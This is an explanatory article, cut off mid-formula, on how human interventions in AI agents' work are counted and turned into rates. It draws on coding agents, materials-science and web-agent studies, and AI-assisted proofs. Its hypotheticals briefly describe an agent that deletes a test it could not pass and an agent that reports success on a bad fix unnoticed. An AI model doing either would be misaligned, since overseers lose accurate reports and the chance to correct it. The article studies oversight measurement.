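# Measuring How Much Human Intervention AI Agents Need per Task

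## What an intervention count is and why it is reported

An intervention count is the number of times a person steps into an AI agent's work after it has begun. The person may approve an action, answer a question, redirect the agent, fix a mistake or do part of the job by hand. Companies that build agents and researchers who test them publish these counts, usually as an average per task or per session. Dividing the count by a stated amount of work gives an intervention rate. Developers of self-driving cars have long reported a similar count of disengagements, which are switches from automated to human control during a test.

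The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. For counting interventions, it is enough to define an agent as an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A tool is any action the model can trigger beyond writing text, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web.

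Software around the model runs the tools, and engineers call that software the harness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, defines the harness by its control loop, its execution of tools and its management of turns. According to the glossary for Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness also holds the permission settings, so the same model may have to wait for a person at every step in one set-up and at none in another.

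### One coding task, from instruction to merged code

Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". (A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as intended.) Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this example and lists what the agent might do: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

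*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that produces such a list for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the developer's instruction to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the user. Everything from the developer's instruction to that message is one turn.

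Before a run, which is one attempt by the agent at one task, the developer writes the instruction and picks a permission mode. The developer may also keep a file of standing project rules that the harness loads each time. These choices affect how many interventions follow, but they are not interventions themselves because the run has not started.

During a run, the permission mode determines how often the agent has to wait for the developer. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes changes, and the developer approves the plan before the agent edits anything. In manual mode, the agent asks before file edits and shell commands, and each "yes" is an approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so few requests reach the developer. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal, whereas earlier versions asked many users to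 approve each action. A new user today would therefore give fewer approvals than a new user a year ago, even with the same model.

The developer can also step in unprompted. Pressing the Escape key stops the agent and cancels the tool call in progress. If the developer types a correction without pressing Escape, the agent reads it after its current tool calls finish and adjusts within the same turn. GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) announced similar mid-session steering for Copilot, the coding agent on its code-hosting site. Counting turns would miss mid-turn corrections because they don't start a new turn.

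Sometimes the agent stops first to ask for information, a choice or permission. This is an agent-initiated stop. Bolin notes that the message at the end of a turn may be a follow-up question rather than an answer.

When the turn ends, the developer reads the result and accepts it or writes back. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram, gets one, and replies that it lacks the bike shed. That reply starts a second turn. It is a correction, meaning an intervention that redirects the agent or repairs its work without the agent asking. The developer could instead rewind the files to an earlier snapshot, which undoes the agent's file edits but not its changes to remote databases or live deployments. Or she could fix the code herself, which is a takeover because she does part of the task in place of the agent.

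Code that works on one developer's machine still has to enter the shared codebase. On GitHub this usually happens through a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before it is merged. Copilot opens pull requests itself, and Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* describes the human steps that follow. The pull request starts as a draft, and a person must approve it before it is merged. Automated test workflows don't run until someone allows them to. A reviewer who wants changes mentions Copilot in a comment, and the agent resumes work. Some repositories require a set number of approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the person who requested the work doesn't count towards that number, so someone else has to review the changes. This second review happens outside the developer's conversation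 with the agent, so a company that counted interventions from its conversation logs would miss it.

The run ends with the merge, or with whatever other result the task calls for. A session, by contrast, is one continuous exchange between a user and an agent product. A Claude Code user can clear the conversation halfway through a task, which starts a new session, or keep one session open for three unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found about four turns in a typical session and about ten agent actions for each human prompt. The first of the four prompts gives an instruction. The other three might be corrections, answers to the agent's questions or new tasks, and a reader can't tell which from the number of turns.

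### Why a success score is not enough

Evaluations of agents commonly report a success score, the share of tasks completed correctly. If one agent fixes failing tests alone and another fixes them after ten corrections from a developer, both get the same score, even though the second took up much of the developer's afternoon and she supplied part of the solution.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a way to keep the two apart. Its measure is the task completion rate under at most *k* human interventions:

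$$\mathrm{TCR}@k = \frac{\text{tasks completed successfully with at most } k \text{ interventions each}}{\text{all tasks in the set}}$$

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and complete eight. The first completes all eight alone, while the second completes two alone and needs ten corrections on each of the other six. With unlimited help, written TCR@∞, both score 0.8, which corresponds to an ordinary benchmark score. TCR@0, the unaided success rate, is the share of attempted tasks that an agent completes correctly with no intervention. It is 0.8 for the first agent and 0.2 for the second.

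The paper counts a narrower kind of intervention than the corrections in this example. The researchers examined the agents' recorded actions, counted those that could not be shown to comply with a security policy, and assumed that a person would approve them. Their figures therefore measure how often an agent would have had to ask permission, not how often it made a mistake that someone had to correct.

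An intervention count is also misleading without a success score for the same tasks. An agent gets a count of zero if it makes a bad fix and reports success, and the developer merges the fix without reading it. An agent that gives up in the first minute also gets a count of zero if nobody steps in.

### What people use the count for

People use intervention counts to estimate how much labour an agent saves, to measure its autonomy, and to check human oversight of it.

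Labour is the most practical of these. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides a language model's estimate of the time an experienced engineer would have needed without AI by the time the person spent working with the agent. METR measured the time spent with the agent by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, partly because people give agents low-value jobs that they would otherwise have skipped.

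For this purpose, fewer interventions are better if the work is equally good, because writing fewer messages can free whole windows of a person's day. But the number of interventions is only loosely related to the time a person spends. METR's method counts six messages in one window as the same amount of time as one, and it counts no time for half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing.

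A labour estimate also has to separate help that people give once from help that they give on every run. *MatHarness* (2026), a study of agents that do research in computational materials science, splits the total number of interventions *H* in two:

$$H = H_{\mathrm{cap}} + H_{\mathrm{run}}$$

The first term, $H_{\mathrm{cap}}$, covers corrections that people wrote into reusable instructions when a problem first arose, such as safeguards for shared processors or a fix for jobs that failed to resume from a checkpoint. Averaged over many later runs, this effort approaches zero per run. The second term, $H_{\mathrm{run}}$, covers the help that each run still needs, and *MatHarness* treats it as the true measure of continuing autonomy. That seems fair for a laboratory that repeats one kind of simulation. A team whose tasks keep changing may have to keep writing new instructions, and leaving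 out that work would overstate the agent's autonomy.

When the aim is to measure autonomy, the intervention count is close to a definition of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses "autonomy" to mean how independently an agent acts without human intervention, so an agent with low autonomy pauses often for approval, and fewer interventions mean more autonomy by definition. But a user can raise autonomy in this sense by changing a permission setting, which doesn't make the agent more capable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) accordingly treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which depends on how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the product is designed.

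A low intervention count is ambiguous as a measure of oversight, which is people's ability to notice what an agent is doing wrong and to stop or correct it in time. The agent may have given people little to correct, or nobody may have been watching. These two readings are easy to confuse. Lassiter and Bent's survey, for example, describes autonomy as operation independent of human intervention, and in the same section lists the human intervention rate as a safety metric, next to the rate of policy violations. A fall in the rate would then be a gain in autonomy, but whether it was also a gain in safety would depend on why it fell.

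A high count also doesn't prove good oversight. Anthropic reports in an engineering post on Claude Code's permission modes that users accept 93% of permission prompts, so most prompts leave the agent's proposed action unchanged. Users may have considered some of those prompts carefully and approved others by reflex, but the log entry is the same for both.

Suppose a developer gives an agent similar jobs on two days. On Monday she works in manual mode, approves twelve actions and makes one correction. On Tuesday she switches to auto mode, approves nothing, makes one correction and fails to notice that the agent has deleted a test it could not pass. Her intervention count falls from thirteen to one. She has probably saved some time, though she may lose it again when someone discovers the missing test. The agent has more autonomy on Tuesday, but oversight is worse, because in manual mode she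 would have had a chance to refuse the deletion.

### One reported fall

In a February 2026 post on agent autonomy, Anthropic reported that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Anthropic concluded that its users are granting the agent more autonomy and, at least inside the company, getting better results with less need to step in. A reader would need more information to judge whether the figures support that conclusion.

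- What did Anthropic count? The post does not define an intervention. An earlier study, Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), found 4.1 human turns per internal transcript in August 2025, the month for which the later post gives 5.4 interventions per session. The two studies must have used different counting rules or different samples.
- Did a session hold as much work in December as in August? If staff had started to open a fresh session for each small job, interventions per session would have fallen with no change in the help each job needed.
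- Did the task mix, the proportions of easy, hard, short and long tasks, stay the same? The doubled success rate applies only to the hardest of four categories, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. The post gives the intervention average for sessions in general. Mixes can shift quickly: in Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months.
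- Were the users the same people, with the same permission settings? If the count includes approvals, a move to automatic approval would lower it at once. Experience could push the other way, since Anthropic found that longer-standing users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.
- What changed in the agent? A better model, a better harness and a longer file of project rules can each reduce the need for help, and only the first is an improvement in the model.
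- Did people check the work as closely in December as they had in August? An intervention log has no entry for a mistake that nobody noticed, so the answer has to come from somewhere else, such as a later review of the finished code.

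## Which human actions count as interventions

Anthropic reported that human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session but did not define "intervention", and researchers who do define the term count different actions. Some include the opening instruction, some include every click on "approve", and others count only the moments when a person takes over from the agent. To compare such figures, a reader needs to know who started each human input, what it did, when it came, and whether the task would have failed without it.

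### Four questions about a human input

An exchange between a person and an agent can start in three ways. The person may interrupt without being asked, the agent may stop to ask something, or the harness may hold an action until someone approves it. Each can become rarer even if the quality of the work stays the same, because users may stop watching, agents may guess instead of asking, or someone may change a permission setting.

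Two frameworks separate the permissions an agent needs from the help it gets. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority, meaning the decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. The paper covers supply chains, where a purchasing agent might have the authority to place any order under 10,000 euros but still consult a manager about each one. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) ranks chemistry agents by the largest cycle of action and feedback they can reliably complete without "mandatory human intervention". An unneeded suggestion from a chemist would not lower an agent's rank, but it would add one to a plain count of human inputs.

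A person can specify the task, clarify it, approve an action, correct the agent, take over part of the work, or restart a stopped run. One message can do two of these things. "Yes, but leave the 2019 files alone" both approves an action and corrects the agent, so a researcher has to decide whether to count messages or acts.

Timing matters most at the start and end of a run. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, with producing the mathematical content of a paper "without any human intervention". The research team had given Aletheia the task of calculating quantities called eigenweights for all classical groups. The description is accurate if interventions begin only after the instruction. But that definition excludes the instruction whether it is one line or ten pages long, even if it contains half the solution. At the end of a run,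 a reviewer who rejects the finished work has clearly intervened in the project, though this may not count as intervening in the run.

A log usually shows who started an exchange, what it did and when it came, but not whether the task would have failed without the input. To find out, someone would have to rerun the agent from the same point without the input, several times, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. The answer also depends on the permission settings, since an approval that is essential in manual mode may be unnecessary in auto mode.

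### One log, four counts

Suppose an analyst at a charity asks an agent to merge two years of donation records into one table. The harness waits for her approval before the agent reads or writes files. During the run, the agent asks two questions, starts to delete donors without a postcode, and loses its connection when her laptop goes to sleep. It then delivers the table, which ends the run. A colleague finds that one month is missing and sends the table back.

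| Human input | Number | Who started it | What it did | When | Would the task have failed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | 1 | Person | Specified the task | At the start | Yes |
| Approvals to read or write files | 6 | Harness | Approved | During | Yes in this permission mode, no in a looser one |
| Answers about currencies and duplicate donors | 2 | Agent | Clarified | During | Perhaps, unless the agent had guessed correctly |
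| Interruption to save the donors without postcodes | 1 | Person | Corrected | During | Yes |
| Manual edit to a misspelt column heading | 1 | Person | Corrected by taking over | During | No |
| Restart after the laptop went to sleep | 1 | Harness | Restarted | During | Yes |
| Review that sends the table back | 1 | Person | Corrected | After | Yes |

There are 13 human inputs. In the broad sense, an intervention is any human action after the start that changes, permits or rescues the agent's work. This excludes only the instruction and leaves 12. Excluding the approvals too leaves 6. A stricter rule counts only unrequested corrections during the run, which leaves the interruption and the manual edit, for a total of 2. It excludes the answers because the agent asked for them, the restart because nothing was wrong with the agent's work, and the review because the run had ended.

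All four rules are reasonable. The count of 13 includes every time someone had to attend to the agent. The count of 6 is useful for comparing products with different permission settings. The count of 2 is closest to the number of mistakes that people caught while the agent was working, but it includes a spelling error and leaves out the missing month. If the charity treated the run as open until the colleague accepted the table, that count would be 3.

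A company that switched from the broadest rule to the strictest could report an 85% fall in interventions with no change in the agent, the user or the task. The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between agents. On the same job, a rival agent working in a looser mode might need no approvals and ask no questions, but the analyst might have to interrupt it five times. The rival would look better under the broadest rule, with 6 human inputs (including the opening instruction) against 13, but worse under the strictest, with 5 corrections against 2.

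### Sixteen interventions in a materials-science project

The *MatHarness* study lists each human intervention, which few studies do. Its agents calculated how the molecules that form during methanol production affect whether zinc atoms in a copper-zinc catalyst sit at the metal's surface or deeper inside. People intervened 16 times during the project, which lasted several weeks, took 13,679 tool calls and about 970 hours of GPU time, and ended with a complete manuscript.

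The harness let people intervene only by sending a guidance message or by approving or rejecting a proposal at a decision point. They could not edit the files directly or steer the agents without being logged. The log is therefore unusually complete, but the number of direct takeovers had to be zero.

| Type of intervention | Number | What people did | Side of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | Set the research question | Per run |
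| Local correction | 3 | Matched calculations to suitable hardware; stopped the agents from killing processes on shared processors; fixed jobs that failed to resume from a checkpoint | One-time |
| Method constraint | 1 | Set a threshold for discarding calculations in which the metal surface had rearranged itself | One-time |
| Goal steering | 2 | Widened the thesis to cover the geometry of the surface; split the work into two papers | Per run |
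| Approval at a decision point | 9 | Chose the proposal, allotted computing time, extended the study to zinc-rich alloys, signed off the final claims, and so on | Per run |

The last column groups the interventions using the study's division between one-time capability building and oversight that every run needs. Four are one-time and twelve are per-run.

*MatHarness* includes the initial specification in its total, so counting only the interventions after it gives 15. Leaving out the nine approvals as well gives 6, but that would be a mistake here because they were some of the most important scientific decisions that people made in the project. They included accepting calculations that had levelled off without fully converging, and moving computing time from one line of research to another. By contrast, when a coding agent asks to run a command, the user's "yes" often adds nothing.

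It can also be hard to tell who did what. According to one part of the study, the agents diagnosed the checkpoint failure, but the list of interventions attributes the fix to a person, and an appendix calls it "a one-time human diagnosis". Similarly, the wider thesis is listed as human steering but described elsewhere as a change the system made in response to its results. If both were credited to the agents, the total would be 14.

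The human count excludes some corrections because another AI made them. A separate auditor agent, which checked the work as it progressed, noticed that the manuscript's central claim compared two crystal surfaces that also differed in how densely molecules covered them. It called for new calculations at matching densities, and these overturned the claim. If a human reviewer had found the flaw, it would have counted as a correction. Instead, the list includes only two related human inputs, an approval to move computing time to the new calculations and an approval of the final claims after the faulty one was removed.

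The study's claim that one-time interventions "amortize toward zero" over later projects depends on how often new problems appear. Let $c_i$ be the number of new fixes that people have to write during project $i$. The average after $n$ projects is

$$\bar{H}_{\mathrm{cap}}(n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

This project needed four fixes, so $c_1 = 4$. If no later project needs a new fix, the average after ten projects is 0.4. If each of the next nine needs two new fixes, the average is 2.2 and stays above 2 however many similar projects follow. The average approaches zero only if new problems become steadily rarer.

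*MatHarness* reports one project, so it provides a value only for $c_1$. None of the four problems recurred after someone wrote the fix into the agents' instructions. This is decent evidence that a written fix prevents the same failure from recurring, at least within one project, but it doesn't show how often new failures will appear, especially with a different material or computing cluster. *MatHarness* acknowledges that it covers a single trajectory and did not measure how much results vary between runs.

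The line between one-time interventions and the rest is also uncertain. One of the nine approvals adopted a uniform grid density for the calculations as a standing rule. Later projects could inherit that rule, so a reader could count the approval as one-time and defend a split of 5 and 11. The threshold for discarding rearranged surfaces counts as one-time, but a different alloy might need a different threshold, so a reader could also defend a split of 3 and 13.

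### When and why people step in

The *MatHarness* list covers one project and a small group of experts. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how interventions differ between users. They asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent's help. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 task records.

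The agent was a browser extension called CowPilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It highlighted each click or text entry before carrying it out. The user could let it continue, pause it or take control. Guo and colleagues defined an intervention as an unbroken stretch of steps in which the human was in control, so letting the agent continue did not count. They measured two quantities for each user:

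$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{number of interventions}}{\text{all steps}} \qquad \text{intensity} = \frac{\text{human steps}}{\text{agent steps}}$$

Suppose the agent takes eight steps and the user takes four. If the user's four steps are consecutive, they count as one intervention and the frequency is 1/12. If agent steps separate all four, they count as four interventions and the frequency is 4/12. The intensity is 0.5 because the user takes four steps either way.

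On the standard tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the user 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 human steps in the dataset, but Guo and colleagues report 1,476, so their figures for human steps need some caution. The dataset also leaves out failed attempts that participants abandoned and restarted, because they could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit.

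Participants said they stepped in when the agent made a mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for the product, or repeating an action that didn't work. They also stepped in when it went against their preferences or could not handle the page, for instance because of a dropdown menu or a captcha. They sometimes took over early to prevent mistakes they could not undo.

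The agent was not always at fault when it went against a user's preferences. Sometimes it ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the user had not stated the preference, as when one asked for toothpaste without naming a brand and realised she cared about the brand only when she saw what the agent was choosing. A more specific instruction would have prevented that intervention. A better agent might have prevented it too, but only by asking first, and some rules would count that question as an intervention.

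Guo and colleagues then used a standard clustering method to sort the users into four groups, based on the frequency and intensity of their interventions, how late in the task they stepped in, and how often they handed control back to the agent.

- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and traded control back and forth with the agent.
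- Hands-off users let the agent complete most tasks alone.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and for short periods, and consistently gave control back.

Everyone used the same agent and half of the tasks were identical, so much of the difference must have come from the users. An intervention count therefore partly measures the user. A company could lower its average by attracting more hands-off users, even if the agent stayed the same. The division into four groups is less certain, because the researchers fixed the number of groups at four and had only 20 people to divide.

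If interventions mostly depend on what the agent is doing, a model should be able to predict them from the web page and the agent's next action. Guo and colleagues tested this on 251 steps, including about 37 where the user intervened. They excluded the hands-off group because its records contained no interventions. Their best model, a version of Google's Gemma they trained on CowCorpus, was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts "no intervention". Unlike that rule, the model correctly predicted some interventions, but only about 8 of the 37, and it raised about 8 false alarms.

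Guo and colleagues report that training raised their models' accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Untrained Gemma was right at only 23.9% of steps because it predicted an intervention almost every time, and most of the improvement came from learning to predict fewer interventions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly without special training, though all three are now old models. The training set had only 1,247 steps, so the result doesn't prove that interventions are inherently unpredictable.

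Guo and colleagues also tested such predictions with users. They fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaVA, for each group of users except the hands-off one, and built these versions into the web agent, which then asked for help only when the model predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people rated the new agent 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the old one. Only four of the sixteen had used both, and the ratings measured satisfaction, not whether the agent completed more tasks correctly.

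### The number and the content of interventions

Counting interventions gives a click on "yes" the same weight as the idea that solves the problem. Suppose a mathematician approves a hundred literature searches and computer checks, then tells the agent to try induction on the number of edges in the graph, and the proof follows. Anyone could have given the approvals, and a change of settings would remove them all. The count would then fall from 101 to 1, although the agent had needed the same hint. The count falls in a similar way when an agent asks once whether a person trusts a data source, instead of asking for ten approvals to use it.

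In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. According to a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the result.

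The word "intellectual" makes this a statement about the content of the authors' messages, so it would be true even if they had typed "keep going" two hundred times, but false if they had sent one message containing the key lemma. Unlike a count of messages, it indicates where the ideas came from. But it doesn't indicate how much of the authors' time the work took, and verifying a proof of this kind can be a lot of work.

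Two other spanning-tree papers from the same month describe the human part differently. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) states that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with" GPT-6 Astra. A reader can't tell from this whether the decisive step came from a person or the model. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) lists the models' contributions part by part. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 helped to draft one section and complete the analysis in an appendix, and GPT-6 Astra helped to refine the algorithm for one range of error probabilities in a theorem. This disclosure is more informative because a reader can match each contribution to a passage, though its phrase "assisted in" could still mean anything from tidying a proof to finding it.

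The amount of human steering can vary widely even when the problem, the model and the result are the same. *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* (Hall, *Scientific American*, July 2026) describes two efforts to construct an efficient form of encryption whose messages nobody can copy. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra work in two-hour stretches, checked its progress after each and redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai used the same model inside a custom system that helps AI models pursue and criticise possible solutions. Both papers credited the model with the core ideas.

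All of Ragavan's redirections would count as interventions, but criticism from the custom system would not, even if it served the same purpose. A count of his redirections would also not show whether he gave the model mathematical ideas or just told it to abandon an approach that wasn't working.

Some researchers have proposed using levels of autonomy to classify human involvement without counting interventions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the degree of human intervention in the scientific process, and notes that the levels do not by themselves measure intelligence or scientific merit. At level 2, people control the research programme and intervene repeatedly. At level 5, the system finds important problems and produces knowledge with no human intervention in the discovery process.

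*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, defines the top level differently. At its highest level, level 4 ("research associate"), the researcher brings an idea and outlines a plan, and the agent works for hours or days. The researcher periodically reads the agent's reports, adjusts the priorities and refines the plan. The guide treats these reviews as part of the design, not as a sign that the agent has fallen short. A mathematician who checks on her agent every evening and changes its direction could therefore place the project at the top of this scale, but not at the top of the one in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

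Levels and written statements depend on the judgement of the people who did the work, who may want more credit for themselves or for the AI. Counts avoid this problem because two outsiders who apply the same clear rule to the same log should get the same count. The outsiders could also write a sentence about what each intervention contributed, as *MatHarness* does. That is practical for its sixteen interventions, but a company with hundreds of thousands of sessions would have to leave most of the reading to another AI model.

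## How interventions are turned into rates

After choosing which human actions to count, researchers have to divide the count by some amount of work. They do this in different ways but often give the resulting rates the same name.

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) defines the human intervention rate as the percentage of trials in which a person had to do anything after the initial request, including give approval. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that combine people and agents, uses the same name for the human share of all steps. The "user intervention rate" in *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from one task to the next, covers corrections, rollbacks and other interventions the user starts, but not approvals. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robots that handle objects, uses the share of time during which an intervention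 is active. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, divides the number of interventions by the number of steps the agent takes.

Suppose an agent makes 20 runs of half an hour each and takes 400 steps in total. People intervene 12 times, in 5 of the runs, with 8 approvals and 4 corrections. The agent spends 30 minutes waiting for them.

| Calculation | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with any intervention ÷ all runs | *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* | 25% |
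| Human steps ÷ human and agent steps | *HAS-Bench* | 2.9% |
| User-started interventions per run | *SEA-Eval* | 0.2 |
| Time under intervention ÷ running time | *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* | 5% |
| Interventions ÷ agent steps | *AI Agent Systems* | 0.03 |

The figures 25% and 2.9% describe the same 20 runs, but a reader who saw them reported for two different products might conclude that the second needs far less help. *AI Agent Systems* also has a per-task formula that averages a quantity $h_i$ over tasks, but it does not state whether $h_i$ is a count or a yes-or-no mark. In this example, the formula gives 0.6 if $h_i$ is a count and 0.25 if it is a mark.

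### Interventions per run, turn, step and hour

The commonest rates share one formula. If $H_i$ is the number of interventions in run $i$ and $W_i$ is the amount of work in that run, then

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\sum_i H_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Setting every $W_i$ to 1 gives interventions per run. This rate is useful for estimating how often someone will have to step in after handing over one task, but it is misleading when task size changes. Suppose a team used to give an agent four one-hour jobs, each with one intervention, and now gives it the whole four-hour project at once. If the project still needs four interventions, the rate rises from 1 to 4 even though the agent hasn't changed.

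Interventions per turn measure how likely a person is to step in before the agent next stops. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupt 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt around 9%. These figures are hard to compare with the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's staff. At a rate of 9%, it would take about 37 turns to reach 3.3 interruptions, but a typical Claude Code session has about four turns. Either the staff sessions were much longer than usual or most of the 3.3 interventions were something other than interruptions.

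The per-turn rate also cannot exceed 1. In Anthropic's data, a turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so each interruption creates another turn. If a user interrupts a task $k$ times and the agent then finishes it, there are $k+1$ turns and the rate is $k/(k+1)$. Tripling the interruptions from three to nine therefore raises the rate by only a fifth, from 0.75 to 0.9.

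Dividing interventions by steps adjusts for the length of a run, but it rewards an agent for taking more steps than it needs. An agent that makes ten small edits where one would do can cut its rate by up to 90%. The rate also depends on how runs are combined. If one run has 1 intervention in 10 steps and another has 1 in 190, pooling them gives 2 in 200, or 1%, which mostly reflects the long run. Averaging the two runs' rates gives 5.3%, because the short run then has equal weight. *AI Agent Systems* pools runs, while *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* averages their rates.

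Interventions per agent-hour show how often a person who watches an agent all day should expect to be needed. Robotics researchers usually turn this rate upside down. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a model for controlling robots, measures the mean time between interventions over a continuous run of length $T$ with $K$ interventions:

$$\mathrm{MTBI} = \frac{T}{K}$$

Speed distorts this measure. An agent that needs two interventions on a two-hour task has an MTBI of one hour. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models generates output 2.5 times as fast. An agent sped up by that factor would finish the task in 48 minutes, and with the same two interventions its MTBI would fall to 24 minutes. A robot that stood still would have no interventions and an infinite MTBI. *Habilis-β* therefore plots MTBI against the number of tasks completed per hour, and treats a method as closer to deployment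 only if it improves both.

Three agents working in parallel for an hour use three agent-hours but only one hour of clock time, so a report of interventions per hour has to state which kind of hour it uses.

### Mandatory approvals per decision

A laboratory that wants to know how much authority an agent has may care less about the number of interruptions than about which decisions need a signature. For this, Li and colleagues propose the mandatory human-intervention rate in their review of chemistry agents:

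$$R_H = \frac{N_{\mathrm{gate}}}{N_{\mathrm{decision}}}$$

$N_{\mathrm{decision}}$ is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow, and $N_{\mathrm{gate}}$ is the number of mandatory gates. A gate is a point where the ordinary workflow cannot continue until a person acts, such as when a person must check a protocol before a robot runs it. Monitoring, emergency stops, later inspection and setting initial constraints do not count as gates, as long as the agent could otherwise proceed.

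An agent that chooses and runs 20 experiments makes 40 consequential decisions if each choice and each execution counts as one. If a chemist has to approve each protocol, there are 20 gates and $R_H$ is 50%. If she approves the same protocols in two batches of ten, there are 2 gates and $R_H$ is 5%, although she reads just as much. If only the executions count as consequential, $R_H$ for the first arrangement is 100%. The rate therefore depends heavily on how the laboratory groups its approvals and lists its decisions. It also ignores unrequested help, so five corrections from the chemist during the experiments would not change it.

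Li and colleagues pair this rate with a loop-completion rate, the share of workflows in which the agent completes a full cycle of action and feedback with no mandatory gate. If one of 40 decisions requires a signature, $R_H$ is 2.5%, but if every workflow has such a signature inside the loop, the loop-completion rate is zero. A reader who saw only one of these figures could think the agent was nearly independent or not independent at all.

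### Time to the first intervention

The most direct measure of how long someone can leave an agent alone is the time from the start of a run to the first intervention. Researchers who build self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and automated equipment carries them out, have a more developed vocabulary for this than those who study coding agents. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) recommends reporting four operational lifetimes. Each is either unassisted or assisted, depending on whether people help keep the equipment going, and either demonstrated, meaning that the laboratory actually ran that long, or theoretical.

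Their own droplet reactor shows how far unassisted and assisted lifetimes can differ. One of its ingredients degraded within two days, so its demonstrated unassisted lifetime was two days. When someone prepared a fresh batch every two days, the reactor could run for up to a month without stopping or needing to be cleaned, which was its demonstrated assisted lifetime. That month would include about 14 visits from a technician, each for a routine refill. A report that gave only one of the two lifetimes would hide either the visits or how routine they were. Coding agents have similar routine needs, such as a login that expires every few hours.

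Theoretical lifetimes can be more misleading than demonstrated ones. According to Volk and Abolhasani, most such laboratories that push liquids through tiny channels have demonstrated lifetimes of hours, but many could in theory run indefinitely with unlimited chemicals. They also ask researchers to state whether a demonstrated lifetime is the maximum or the average across trials, and consider the average more important. If nine runs stop after an hour and one lasts 20 hours, the maximum is 20 hours and the average is 2.9 hours.

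The average time to first intervention leaves out everything that happens afterward. One agent might need a single answer after ten minutes and then work all day without help, while another works for two hours and then needs help every five minutes. The second agent scores better on this measure, but most people would rather supervise the first.

### Unaided success, HITL load and TCR@k

None of the rates so far includes whether the agent did the task correctly. The unaided success rate does. If $s_i$ is 1 when task $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

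$$\text{unaided success rate} = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } s_i = 1 \text{ and } H_i = 0}{N}$$

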